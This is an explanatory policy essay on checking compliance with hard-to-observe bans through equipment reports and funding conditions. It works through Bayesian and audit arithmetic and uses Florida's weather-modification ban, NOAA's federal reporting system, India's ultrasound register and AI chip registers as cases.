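# Monitoring a ban through equipment reports and funding conditions, from weather modification to AI training

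## How a government can monitor a ban without watching the banned act

Proxy monitoring means checking compliance with a ban by observing something linked to the banned act instead of the act itself. Governments use it when the act is hard to observe. A doctor can privately reveal the sex of a fetus in one sentence. A plane can seed clouds in minutes, and it looks like any other plane from the ground. A data centre training a forbidden AI model draws power much like one answering customers' questions. An inspector would have to be in the right place at the right moment, and might still not recognise the banned act.

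Direct observation and self-declaration are the more familiar ways to check compliance. In direct observation, someone watches the act or the material, in person or through a device. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, uses cameras and seals when no inspector is there. In self-declaration, the party under the ban reports on its own conduct, which takes little effort but is easy to fake. The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* describes an operator who takes nuclear material and leaves the accounting records unchanged, so that only an inspector who measures the containers will find the gap. With a proxy, the government asks about something easier to check than the conduct, such as whether a clinic owns an ultrasound machine, and infers the conduct from the answer. These methods can be combined. For example, an owner who fills in a form about his own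 machine is making a self-declaration about a proxy.

Criminal law has an older, similar idea. *Proxy Crimes* (Bystranowski and Mungan, 2022) gives that name to offences that punish barely wrongful conduct because it tends to accompany a wrong that is hard to deter or prove. Its classic example is the possession of burglar's tools. Proxy monitoring is milder, since owning the equipment stays lawful and someone only has to report it, but like laws against burglar's tools, it covers things that also have lawful uses. The paper describes *Benton v. United States* (1956), in which police found a sledgehammer, an axe, two wrecking bars and a hacksaw in the trunk of a man's car, and a court convicted him for having them. On appeal, Judge Bazelon struck down the statute because tools with so many legitimate uses had no "rational connection" with a guilty intent. He thought the inference might be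 fair for something like opium, but most of the things governments ask about in proxy monitoring are more like the axe. They are dual-use equipment, which has ordinary lawful uses but can also serve the banned act.

### Equipment reports

An equipment report is a legally required notice that someone owns, sells or moves dual-use equipment or has it at a site. A reporting rule has to specify who reports, what triggers a report, who reads it and what happens next.

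Owners know the most about their equipment, but an owner who is breaking the ban has a strong reason not to report the equipment. Many schemes therefore use third-party reporters, such as airports, sellers or cloud providers. Banks already report suspected financial crime. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites a suspicious-activity report that a US bank filed in the early 2010s, which led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of over $100 million. However, third parties may not know what the equipment is for, and they may not want to lose a customer.

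The trigger is the fact that obliges the reporter to file. It can be a capability (the device could do the banned thing), a quantity, or an event such as a sale. Purpose often separates the banned act from a lawful one, but it makes a poor trigger because an airport manager or a shopkeeper cannot see it. A broad trigger based on capability covers many innocent owners, while a narrow one encourages violators to buy a device that falls just outside it.

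An agency then has to check the reports, preferably against another record such as sales or licences, and decide which ones to follow up. Having the equipment does not prove that the owner broke the ban. Follow-up means a question to the owner, an inspection, and perhaps a prosecution for the banned act. Florida bans weather modification, for example, and the Florida Statutes' *Reporting on geoengineering and weather modification activities on public infrastructure; penalty* (2025) requires airport operators to report suitably equipped aircraft every month to the state transport department, which sends aggregated reports to the environmental agency and to law enforcement.

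A clean report is one with nothing to declare. How much it should reassure a government depends partly on coverage, the share of the ways to commit the banned act that involve the reported equipment or, where the government works through money, the funded body. Customs records of AI chip imports, an example from Wasil and colleagues, miss a country that makes its own chips or relies on older ones, however carefully officials read the records.

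### Funding conditions

A funding condition is a term that recipients must meet to get and keep public money. The recipient first promises to comply, usually by signing a certificate before receiving any money. Someone then checks compliance through an audit, site visit or review of documents. If the recipient has broken the terms, the government may stop the next instalment or demand back what it has already paid. Florida uses a funding condition to enforce its airport reporting duty. An airport that fails to report loses state support, regardless of what the aircraft were doing.

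People often describe funding conditions as a form of monitoring, and by themselves they are not. A funding condition is an incentive. It gives the recipient a reason to comply, and it leaves the government as ignorant as before about whether the recipient does. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, a paper on arms control, lists among the goals of verification both the assurance that the other side is complying and the deterrence of violations. The two can come apart. If every recipient signs the certificate, violators included, a drawer full of signatures looks the same whether the ban is holding or not. The government learns something only when somebody checks, or when the person who certifies has actually looked and would suffer for lying. (A refusal to sign may be a small clue, but organisations turn down public money for all sorts of reasons.)

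Checking is also where the cost lies, and a formula in the IAEA's glossary gives a feel for how much is enough. To have a chance β of missing every defect among N items of which D are defective, an inspector must examine about

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

items. The agency uses it for containers of nuclear material, but it fits grant recipients equally well. Suppose 100 bodies take the money and 5 of them are cheating. An auditor who picks 13 at random has about an even chance of hitting at least one cheat, and one who wants a 90% chance must pick 37. These figures assume that an audit always finds the violation once it reaches the right body. They also look better from the auditor's chair than from the cheat's: with 13 audits, each individual violator still has an 87% chance of being left alone.

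### What a report is worth

Three numbers determine how far a report should change anyone's mind. The prior chance of a violation, v, is what a sensible official would believe before reading it. The detection rate, s, is the share of real violations that the proxy flags, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of lawful cases that it flags. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A once B is known, Bayes' theorem gives

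P(violation | flag) = vs / (vs + (1 − v)f)

P(violation | clean report) = v(1 − s) / (v(1 − s) + (1 − v)(1 − f))

Take s = 0.6 and f = 0.05, and imagine 1,000 sites of which 100 are breaking the ban, so that v = 10%. The proxy flags 60 of the violators and 45 of the 900 lawful sites. Of 105 flags, 60 are right, or about 57%. Among the 895 clean reports there are 40 violators, about 4.5%. So a flag raises the chance of a violation from 10% to 57%, and a clean report roughly halves it. The same proxy gives very different answers when violations are rarer:

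| Prior chance of a violation | After a flag | After a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.04% |

In the bottom row, nearly 99 in 100 flags fall on lawful sites. There are so many lawful sites that the 5% flagged by mistake far outnumber the real cases, even though the proxy is as accurate as in the other rows. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through this problem for software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson supposed a small installation that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. With a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, only 58% of alarms would be right. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be right even if detection were perfect, and he expected that by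 then nobody would react to the alarms. An agency with a few investigators and a stack of equipment reports could easily face the same problem.

A flag is also stronger evidence than a clean report. A flag from the proxy above multiplies the odds of a violation by s/f, which is 12, while a clean report multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f), or about 0.42. For a clean report to be strong evidence of compliance, s has to be close to 1, which is impossible if the scheme has poor coverage.

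If s and f are both 0, a clean report gives the reader no information, because violators and lawful sites all file clean reports. An unchecked certificate meets both conditions, since everybody signs and nobody triggers a flag, so v does not change. If s = 0 but f is still 5%, only lawful sites are flagged, and a clean report slightly raises the chance of a violation, from 10% to 10.5%.

A monitoring system should be judged by its false-alarm rate as well as its detection rate. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) points out that an agency that reports a violation on any evidence at all would score 100% for detection. He reports that in 1979 the US Defense Secretary, Harold Brown, described intelligence ratings based on detection alone, with "high confidence" meaning a 90% to 100% chance of detecting a violation. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for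 Achieving Timely Detection* reports that advisers to the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, had proposed provisional values for both the detection probability and the false-alarm probability in 1977. The agency's glossary now gives 1% as an example of the false-alarm probability it would choose for a statistical test.

O'Neill also shows why v depends on the quality of monitoring. Better monitoring deters violations, so an official who knows that monitoring has improved should expect fewer of them and be more doubtful that any given flag is a real one. Suppose the detection rate rises from 60% to 90% while false alarms stay at 5%. If v stayed at 10%, a flag would mean a 67% chance of a violation, up from 57% under the old system. But if the improvement deters half the violators and v drops to 5%, a flag means only a 49% chance. O'Neill counts evidence as most ambiguous when it leaves the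 chance of a violation at 50%, so the flags have become more ambiguous even though the system is better. Officials in the Reagan administration had asked for arms verification that left little ambiguity, and O'Neill thought they were asking for the wrong thing.

Regulators have to estimate the inputs to this arithmetic. They can estimate f by following up flags and counting how many point to lawful sites. The detection rate is much harder to estimate, because that requires counting the violations nobody noticed. Axelsson concedes that the basic probabilities in his example are subjective, and for most bans on hidden acts, v and s are educated guesses too.

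### How much money it takes

For a funding condition the matching calculation concerns leverage: how much the funded body would lose, compared with what it would gain by breaking the ban. A body that weighs only money complies if

p × L > G

where p is the chance of being caught, L the loss if that happens and G the gain from violating. Equivalently, the leverage L/G must exceed 1/p. A laboratory that would lose a $1 million grant and could gain $100,000 by cheating will comply if it thinks its chance of being caught is above 10%. In the audit example, where each violator faced a 13% chance, the money at stake has to be nearly eight times the gain. If nobody checks, p is zero, and no grant is large enough.

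Weissenberger's model of two treaty partners gives the same inequality when the inspector never accuses the innocent. If false accusations do happen, the condition becomes stricter because complying no longer guarantees the money. In that case p × L must exceed G + f × K, where K is what a compliant body loses when the government wrongly accuses it and f is how often that occurs. If the laboratory above faced a 5% risk of losing its grant while innocent, the chance of catching it when guilty would have to rise from 10% to 15% to have the same effect. Enforcement that catches more violators can therefore still weaken a ban if it also wrongly accuses more compliant bodies.

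Weissenberger sorts treaty partners into compliers, who would keep the rules anyway; violators, whom no available level of detection will stop; and deterrables, who fall in between. Funding conditions work on the deterrables. The calculation doesn't apply to a body that breaks the ban for ideological reasons or never wanted the grant, and a body that can replace the money elsewhere has a smaller L than the size of its grant suggests.

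### Training compute and AI chips

Developers train an AI model by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on specialised processors, or AI chips. Training compute is the total number of those operations, counted in FLOP, while FLOP/s is the speed at which hardware performs them. A cluster that sustains 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for 100 days performs about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Chips differ in speed, so it helps to count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the quantity of AI chips that matches the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. A chip register is an official record of who holds AI chips, how many and where.

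Such a register uses chips as a proxy for training compute, which is itself a proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say they use limits on training compute because AI safety is too poorly understood for a more direct test of danger, and they propose tracking chips to check the compute. Even a complete register would not show what the chips are doing, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a further check that declared chips are doing permitted work, such as running existing models, rather than large-scale training.

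## Florida's ban on weather modification and its airport reports

Weather modification in the United States is mostly cloud seeding. An operator releases tiny particles, usually of silver iodide, into a cloud so that the water in it freezes or gathers into drops and falls. At least nine states, including California, Texas and Utah, had seeding programmes in July 2024, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025). Solar geoengineering, which is much rarer, is meant to cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example with particles released high in the atmosphere.

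Florida had no known programme of either kind. Mulligan and Prator report in *Florida airports told to comply with weather modification ban. Have they?* that the state had required a licence for weather modification since 1957 and that nobody had applied for one in 67 years. Many supporters of a ban worried that the white lines behind jets are chemicals sprayed on purpose, a debunked belief known as "chemtrails". The lines are contrails, which form when water in the hot exhaust freezes in cold air.

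In 2025 the state replaced the licence with a ban. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to geoengineering and weather modification activities* (2025), usually known as SB 56, makes it a felony to release a chemical, a substance or an apparatus into Florida's air "for the express purpose" of affecting the weather, the temperature, the climate or the intensity of sunlight. The maximum penalty rose from 60 days in jail and a $500 fine under the old licensing law to five years in prison and a $100,000 fine ($5,000 for someone operating an aircraft).

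An early version of the bill relied on the public to report violations. The Senate's Rules Committee added the airports' duty to report on 26 March 2025.

### An equipment test and a purpose test

The monthly reports from public-use airports began on 1 October 2025. They cover aircraft carrying any part or device "which may be used to support" a release into the air for the express purpose of changing the weather. An airport reports such an aircraft if it is parked on the property or lands, takes off, stops over or refuels there.

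That wording combines two tests. "May be used" concerns what the equipment can do, which an airport worker can sometimes judge by looking at it, while "express purpose" concerns what the operator intends. The ban needs the purpose test, because without it a farmer spraying a field might be committing a felony. The reporting duty is harder to apply, because the worker can see the tank and nozzles but has to guess the operator's intent.

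Crop-dusters and mosquito-control planes are hard to classify because they carry equipment for releasing chemicals into the air but have an obvious lawful use. Florida already licenses pilots who spray pesticides, as the University of Florida's agricultural extension service, UF/IFAS, explains, and the state has separate registration rules for mosquito-control pesticides. Spraying insecticide does not break the weather ban, but SB 56 does not exempt these planes from the airport reports. An airport that reports planes based on their capability should include them every month, while one that reports based on purpose should never include them. Federal rules on reporting weather modification are clearer on a similar point because they exempt fans, sprays and small heaters that protect crops from frost.

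The law could have used a narrower trigger for reports. The Senate's staff analysis describes planes that seed clouds with flares, which either burn on racks under the wings or drop from the belly. Although a rule that named flare racks would miss some newer methods, such as nozzles that spray electrically charged water, airport staff could learn to recognise the racks, and the rule would not cover crop-dusters.

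The state's paperwork is inconsistent about which equipment counts. *Geoengineering and Weather Modification Activities* (2025), a November memo from the Florida Department of Transportation to all public-use airports, repeats the words "may be used" in its summary of the law. The declaration that airport staff must certify omits those words and covers components "to support" a release made for the express purpose the law prohibits. The memo's model notice to pilots mentions only "weather modification or geoengineering equipment", so the pilot decides whether a spray tank qualifies.

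Airports seem to have chosen to report planes based on their purpose rather than their equipment. The Orlando television station News 6 obtained the state's records for October and November for its report *Where the chemtrails aren't* (2025). Every public airport in Florida had answered "No" to the form's questions about aircraft based there and aircraft passing through. It is hard to believe that no plane with spraying equipment used any of these airports in two months. Leaving such planes out is sensible and keeps the false-alarm rate close to zero, but it means that airports are reporting on a plane's purpose, which they usually cannot see. News 6 found growing confusion among airport staff about what the state wanted them to find.

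### How the monthly report became a daily check

SB 56 requires one report a month, and the memo of 15 November 2025 added further requirements. Airport staff must certify that they check every day for aircraft equipped for weather modification, and the department may ask to see their daily logs. Airports must also publish a notice in the federal guide that pilots use, telling anyone with such equipment to contact the airport before arriving. The memo says this requires a system for granting prior permission and staff to answer the telephone. New leases for hangars and parking spaces must require tenants to report equipped aircraft. Every airport must also share a link to StopChemTrails.com, the state's website for weather-modification complaints.

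The permission and lease requirements add self-declaration to a scheme that began with third-party reporters. This makes sense because the pilot is the one person who certainly knows what the equipment is for. But a pilot who is about to commit a felony is unlikely to declare it in advance, so the new duties would mostly help an airport learn about operators who are passing through to lawful work in another state or who have never heard of the ban.

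Some airports had acted before the memo. Wilder's *Florida Bans Weather Modding and Geoengineering Aircraft at Public Airports* reports that Palm Beach and Daytona Beach had posted notices in the federal system closing their fields to equipped aircraft that lacked prior permission. Jacksonville's airports gave the public a number to call, according to *Florida Statute 332.0075*, the Jacksonville Aviation Authority's web page on its reporting duties.

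The daily check can cost a large airport very little. Tampa International told Mulligan and Prator that it had spent nothing extra. Its airfield staff already inspected the tarmac for debris, and now also looked for weather-modification equipment. This probably doesn't involve inspecting each aircraft very closely.

Smaller airports may struggle more. Allan Penksa, who runs Gainesville Regional Airport, said that his staff of 33 don't see every plane land and take off. Mainstreet Daily News' *Florida legislation to impact Gainesville airport, increase administration burden* reports that he expected to need an agreement with the private company that handles small aircraft there. He also asked what would happen if the airport accidentally missed a plane fitted with spray equipment and the state found out. SB 56 doesn't distinguish an honest mistake from a refusal to report, and it bars the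 transport department from spending state money on a project at an airport that is "not in compliance" until the airport complies.

The journalist Megan O'Neill (2025) reports in *Florida Airports Must File Monthly Weather Modification Device Reports* that the department's grants to airports totaled more than $112 million in the previous year. That averages about $900,000 for each of the 125 public-use airports that Wilder counts, although the actual grants surely vary a great deal. In July 2025 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wrote to the airports and threatened them with the loss of this money if they did not report.

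Filing a form is a small burden compared with losing a grant, so the funding condition gives airports a strong reason to file. It gives them much less reason to file accurately. An airport that answers "No" every month keeps its money unless somebody later shows that the answer was wrong, while one that answers "Yes" may have police asking about a tenant. Someone seeding clouds loses nothing when an airport's grant stops and faces only the criminal penalty.

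Mulligan and Prator found that by 8 December 2025 the state's public database listed every public airport as compliant, which left the department no grounds for withholding money. The map on the state's website showed that airports had filed their reports but not what the airports had found, so News 6 had to make public records requests to get the findings.

### No flags from airports, thousands from the public

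SB 56 also set up a complaint line, which the Department of Environmental Protection runs. The line opened on 1 July 2025 and takes reports online, by email and by telephone. Mulligan and Prator report more than 6,500 submissions by early October. By March 2026 the total had passed 20,000, according to Action News Jax, a television station in Jacksonville. None had produced evidence of weather modification. The department said many people had mistaken contrails or ordinary clouds for it. It also said it had received no report or evidence of anyone holding the prohibited equipment.

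The complaints produced 20,000 flags and the airport reports apparently produced none, and neither turned up a violation. The complaints are easier to interpret. People complain when they see streaks in the sky, which depend on air traffic and the weather, and a real seeding flight might not leave a streak. A complaint is therefore about as likely on a day with no violation as on a day with one, so it hardly changes the odds that a violation occurred.

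None of the 20,000 complaints has led to a confirmed case. If investigators had properly examined every one, this would show that true complaints are rare, because even if only 1 in 6,700 had been true, they would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the department told Mulligan and Prator only that it reviews each report and refers those with "actionable information" to the appropriate authority. It did not say how many it had investigated. Even if true complaints are rare, violations may not be, because people can only report the violations they notice.

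The airports' clean reports are harder to judge because nobody knows how often staff would detect a seeding plane. Suppose they would recognise half of the seeding planes that used their airport and never raise a false alarm. An official who initially put the chance that a given airport was hosting such a plane at 1 in 1,000 would lower it to about 1 in 2,000 after a clean report. This would reduce his concern only slightly, because he had little to begin with.

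A committed believer in secret spraying could learn much more from the same reports. Someone who was 90% sure that planes were operating from an airport should be about 82% sure after one clean month and about 12% sure after six, assuming the staff have an independent 50% chance of spotting the plane each month. If the staff don't know what the equipment looks like, they will miss it every time, and six clean reports provide little more evidence than one. A believer who thinks the airport is part of the scheme has no reason to change their mind.

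The low starting suspicion rests on evidence from outside the airports. No one had applied for a licence, and Wilder, citing the fact-checking site PolitiFact, adds that nobody had reported weather modification in Florida to the federal government. These records prove little about a secret operator, who would hardly have applied for a licence, but they suggest that Florida had no open industry for the ban to close down. One sponsor, Representative Kevin Steele, disagreed. Florida Politics' *‘This bill is crazy’* reports his claim that lawmakers had heard from someone whose company puts "a lot of chemicals" into the air in Florida and several other states.

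The state could measure the airports' detection rate directly by borrowing a plane with flare racks, parking it at a few airports without warning and seeing which ones report it. If most of them did, a monthly "No" would be some evidence that no such plane was there, but it would be no evidence if none of them did.

### Releases that avoid public airports

SB 56 bans releases "by any means", but even attentive airport staff can report only what passes through their airport. The Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2025) describes the airports that must report as publicly owned, so the reporting duty doesn't cover private airfields. A plane could also take off in a neighbouring state, seed clouds over Florida and fly home without landing in Florida. The Senate's analysis describes other methods that may not involve an airport, such as cloud seeding from generators on the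 ground and newer methods that use drones or balloons.

The act defines "aircraft" broadly enough to include balloons, so a public airport's monthly report would have to include any balloon there that carries weather modification equipment. But people can launch balloons without an airport.

Make Sunsets, a two-person start-up, has been releasing balloons of this sort. It fills them with sulphur dioxide, a gas that can form reflective particles, and sells "cooling credits" to customers who want to offset warming. In April 2025 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025) demanded information from the company within 30 days, using its power under the Clean Air Act to require facilities to report on their operations. According to the agency's announcement, the company's website described more than 124 launches, and EPA officials did not know where the launches had taken place or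 where the gas came from.

Make Sunsets would commit a felony if it launched a balloon in Florida to dim the sun, but the airport reports would not show the launch. The company advertises its work to sell credits, so the EPA did not need equipment reports to learn about it. Someone who released balloons quietly and had nothing to sell would be much harder to find.

Coverage could also get worse over time. Before the ban, a cloud-seeding company would probably have chosen whichever airport was convenient, but now it has a reason to choose a private strip. The planes most likely to appear in the reports belong to people who don't know about the law or don't think it applies to them.

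### Federal reports from the operators themselves

The federal government collects reports from the operators themselves. Under the Weather Modification Reporting Act of 1972, anyone who modifies the weather in the United States must notify the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) at least 10 days beforehand and send a final report within 45 days of finishing. Anyone who knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $10,000. Operators know why they are releasing the material, so this system avoids Florida's problem of determining purpose. They also have much less reason to hide the activity, because it is legal under federal law.

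Even so, the records are poor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked a sample of 111 of the 1,084 files in NOAA's public database. In *Weather Modification* (2026), it estimated that 78% of initial reports had at least one error, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 86%. About a third of initial reports lacked the required map of the area. Errors were less common in reports filed after work had begun, at about 21%.

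Missing reports matter more for monitoring. The auditors compared the database with the websites of ten states with ongoing weather modification and found that four had publicly listed activities missing from the database. Two operators also produced emails and other evidence of reports they had sent to NOAA that the auditors could not find in the database. A missing record can therefore mean that nothing happened, that the operator didn't report an activity or that the government lost the report. This also weakens the claim that Florida had no weather modification, which rests on NOAA having no record of any.

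NOAA does not look for unreported activity. Its officials told the auditors that they contact operators when someone alerts them and have never imposed a fine. One state official said there was "no reason to report". NOAA believes it oversees the reporting but has no authority over the activities.

The system is especially weak on solar geoengineering. Only four of the 1,084 files described any, under labels such as "marine boundary layer" or with no label. The forms have barely changed since 1974 and ask for a target area on the ground, which makes little sense for someone trying to cool a whole region or the planet. In one case NOAA learned from outside sources about an operator who had not known that the law applied, and asked for reports after the fact.

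The auditors recommended written procedures for checking reports, clearer instructions for operators and regular contact with operators and local officials. NOAA agreed, but in May 2026 GAO still listed recommendations as open. That month, leaders of the House Science Committee cited the audit when they asked NOAA to explain how it carries out the 1972 law (*Babin, McCormick Request NOAA Briefing on Marine Cloud Brightening and Geoengineering Oversight*).

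Operators often fail to report weather modification to the federal government even where it is legal, so Florida should not infer much from a lack of reports by people who would be admitting to a felony. Florida improved on the federal design by requiring airports to report instead. Airports have no stake in weather modification and have state money to lose, but they know far less about the activity than operators do. Neither government routinely checks for activity missing from the reports.

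### The case for the ban and the case against it

Supporters present the law mainly as prevention. In his letter to the airports, Uthmeier said they were "most likely to catch those who seek to weaponize science". In a passage quoted in One Mile at a Time's *Florida Airports Ordered To Report “Weather Modification” Activities*, he also suggested that cloud seeding might have contributed to the deadly floods in Texas in July 2025, and said Florida's law was meant to prevent anything similar. PolitiFact, as Wilder quotes it, found no evidence that the activities reported to NOAA had caused floods or other natural disasters. Still, a state can want control over who seeds its clouds without believing the Texas theory. A ban can deter companies that have not yet arrived, and raising the penalty from a $500 fine to a felony would make most companies hesitate.

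Another argument for the law is that checking could separate fact from fiction. News 6 describes the legislature as wanting to make sure that the white lines in the sky were only contrails. But complaints rose after public airports began reporting, from roughly 70 a day before early October to about 90 a day over the following five months. The weather affects how many contrails people can see, so the rise may have nothing to do with the law, but there is no sign that clean reports have reassured anyone. Corey Simma, a meteorologist at Action News Jax, thought the complaint line could help if the department used it to explain contrails to callers, though he expected many of them to keep their views.

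Critics think the law reinforces the belief it is supposed to test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* argues that laws based on misinformation make the misinformation more credible and visible. Florida has given this argument some support by requiring airports to advertise a website called StopChemTrails.com, although the state's environmental department attributes many of the complaints to contrails and ordinary clouds. The federation also mocks the state for claiming success against something that was not happening, comparing this to banning rocks from floating. It prefers open, supervised experiments because a ban on research prevents scientists from finding out whether geoengineering techniques are safe.

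The critics' complaints about cost are harder to assess, because the legislature's analysts expected extra costs for airports and both state departments but could not estimate them. Representative Anna Eskamani called the complaint line unnecessary and said the money could go to teachers' pay or affordable housing. Before the bill passed, she had also warned that people could report something as suspicious without consulting a meteorologist, so reports would come in "nonstop" and bog down the department. The 20,000 complaints suggest she was right about the volume.

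Eskamani and another Democrat, Ashley Gantt, also questioned whether Florida could police airports, which generally fall under federal jurisdiction. The Senate's analysis notes that courts have read federal aviation law as displacing state rules on aviation safety. States also cannot set their own emission standards for aircraft. A requirement to count planes and file a form seems fairly easy to defend, particularly when the state attaches it to its own grants. A notice that bars certain aircraft from a runway unless they have prior permission comes closer to deciding who may fly where, and may be more open to challenge. The House passed the bill anyway, 82 to 28, and two Republicans joined the Democrats in voting against it.

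Other legislatures have considered bans, but few have passed them. Tennessee passed the first, in 2024, and Louisiana also has one. The Federation of American Scientists counts 70 bills in 29 states in a single legislative session, of which one became law. In Congress, Representative Greg Steube of Florida introduced a nationwide ban, H.R. 7452, in February 2026. Anyone who "knowingly" modifies the weather would face up to five years in prison under the bill, according to Fleetwood's *Federal Bill Would Ban Geoengineering, Aerosol Injection, and Weather Modification Nationwide*, a newsletter article that urges readers to support it.

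It is unclear whether any other state has copied the airport rule. A 2026 Mississippi bill, SB 2418, uses nearly the same "express purpose" wording as Florida's law. According to Fleetwood's *Mississippi Senate Introduces Bill to Ban Geoengineering, Weather Modification*, the state's pollution commission would enforce the ban, with fines of at least $500,000. Fleetwood does not mention airports.

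## India's ban on fetal sex determination and its register of ultrasound machines

Many Indian families want at least one son, partly because sons inherit and daughters need dowries. The natural ratio is 950 to 970 girls per 1,000 boys, according to *Does a Legal Ban on Sex-Selective Abortions Improve Child Sex Ratios?* (Nandi and Deolalikar, 2013). In India's census, the ratio among children aged six and under fell from 964 in 1971 to 914 in 2011. Some girls died of neglect in infancy. Many others were never born, because ultrasound and other tests let parents learn the sex of a fetus and abort it if it was female. By one estimate, parents aborted as many as 480,000 fetuses a year for this reason between 1995 and 2005.

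India banned fetal sex determination in 1994, but it could hardly ban ultrasound itself, which doctors use to date pregnancies and look for abnormalities. Someone checking the anatomy may see the sex without trying. It is a crime for anyone to tell the parents "by words, signs or in any other manner", so a nod is enough to break the law. Everyone in the room usually wants the disclosure kept secret, and the abortion that follows may also look lawful. Dasgupta and Sharma (2021), in *Can Legal Bans on Sex Detection Technology Reduce Gender Discrimination?*, point out that the abortion usually takes place outside the ultrasound clinic, which makes it hard to prove that sex was the reason.

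Florida has no confirmed violations of its weather modification ban, so nobody can tell whether its airport reports prevent any. India's ban is more informative because many violations together change the birth statistics, even though each one is hidden.

### What the law makes people register and report

The Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act took effect in 1996. An amendment in 2003 extended it to methods of choosing a baby's sex before conception and tightened the rules on ultrasound. The law has since been known as the Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques (PCPNDT) Act.

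Clinics must register before they offer prenatal tests. Since the amendment, nobody may sell an ultrasound machine, or any other equipment "capable of detecting sex of foetus", to an unregistered buyer. Makers and dealers must also regularly send the authorities lists of their customers. The rule depends on what the machine can do, so it covers a heart specialist's scanner as well as an obstetrician's.

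For each scan of a pregnant woman, the clinic fills in Form F, which records who referred her, the medical reason for the scan, what the doctor found, and the number and sex of the children she already has. The woman declares that she does not want to know the sex of the fetus, and the doctor declares that he has not revealed it. Clinics send monthly reports to a district official, who can search the premises and seal or seize machines. A first offence carries up to three years in prison and a fine of 10,000 rupees, and a repeat offence up to five years and 50,000 rupees. A doctor can also lose his licence.

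The sales lists come from third parties, and officials can compare them with the register of clinics to find undeclared machines. Form F, by contrast, is a self-declaration, and a doctor who reveals a fetus's sex will sign the same statement as one who doesn't. The law treats an incomplete or inaccurate form as a breach of the ban itself unless the doctor proves otherwise. This makes sloppy doctors easier to punish, but a dishonest doctor can avoid this rule by filling in the form carefully.

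### Whether more girls were born

Maharashtra, a large western state, had banned sex determination in 1988, so the national law changed little there. Nandi and Deolalikar used it as a comparison. They matched villages and towns in the 1991 and 2001 censuses and asked whether the ratio of girls to boys fell less where the ban was new. It fell on average in every group of villages, but it fell further in Maharashtra:

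| Villages compared | Change in Maharashtra (girls per 1,000 boys) | Change where the ban was new |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-districts along Maharashtra's border | −20.3 | −13.5 |
| Border districts, leaving out those sub-districts | −26.6 | −6.8 |
| Maharashtra and the other major states | −28.4 | −8.8 |

After adjusting for literacy, village size and similar differences, Nandi and Deolalikar estimate that the ban led to 14 to 26 more girls per 1,000 boys, or at least 106,000 more girls. They found no significant effect along the Maharashtra border, perhaps because couples in Maharashtra had been crossing it for scans until the national ban stopped them, although an ineffective ban would have produced the same result. For towns, they found a significant effect only in the nationwide sample.

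The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the national ban, the ratio would have fallen as steeply elsewhere as in Maharashtra. If ultrasound clinics were spreading faster in Maharashtra than elsewhere during the 1990s, the same gap could have appeared without the law. Nandi and Deolalikar checked earlier trends and conceded that the evidence for their assumption was not fully conclusive.

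Rastogi and Sharma's 2020 Ashoka University working paper, *Unwanted Daughters*, relied less on Maharashtra by adding a second comparison state, Jammu and Kashmir, which had no ban until 2002. It also compared families within each state by the sex of their first child. Parents rarely select the sex of a first baby, but those whose first is a girl are much more likely to select later. An effective ban should therefore raise the share of girls among later births mainly in those families.

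After the ban, the chance that a later child was a girl rose by 2.5 percentage points more in families with a firstborn girl than in families with a firstborn boy, according to Rastogi and Sharma's analysis of birth histories from about 235,000 women. A rise of that size would take a group with 850 girls per 1,000 boys to about 940. The effect was just over 4 points in the poorest 60% of households and not significant in the richest 40%, probably because wealthier parents could still pay for an illegal scan. When Rastogi and Sharma compared children of the same mother, the effect was no longer statistically significant. *Banning sex-selective abortion has unintended effects on the health and education* (Sharma, 2023) says that later work did find the effect in such comparisons.

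*Missing Girls in India* (Sahni, Verma and colleagues, 2008), a study of delivery records from one Delhi hospital, is often contrasted with these results. It found 855 girls per 1,000 boys in 1995, shortly before the ban took effect, and 865 in 2005, and concluded that the law had had little impact. But it used a single year of births to represent each decade, so both figures are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 816 to 895 for 1995 and 814 to 918 for 2005. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 55 to a rise of about 75, a range that easily includes the effect Nandi and Deolalikar found. The study also had no comparison group, and most Indian births at the time took place at home.

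The hospital's records show that sex selection was still common. Among second children whose older sibling was a girl, there were 610 girls per 1,000 boys in the mid-1990s and 629 a decade later.

### How a ban can work while the ratio gets worse

The number of girls per 1,000 boys among young children nationally fell from 945 in 1991 to 927 in 2001 and 914 in 2011. This fall shows only that the ban did not fully offset the other pressures on the ratio, though many people took it as proof that the ban had failed. Ultrasound was becoming cheaper and easier to find. Parents also wanted fewer children, and a couple who plan to have two are less willing to leave a son to chance than a couple who plan to have five. If the ban added 14 to 26 girls per 1,000 boys nationally, the 2001 figure without it would have been between 901 and 913, and the fall since 1991 would have been at least 32 points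 instead of 18.

For the same reason, a rising ratio would not prove that the ban was working. To estimate a ban's effect, researchers need a believable account of what would have happened without it, and the best one they have for India relies on two states that were unusual in other ways.

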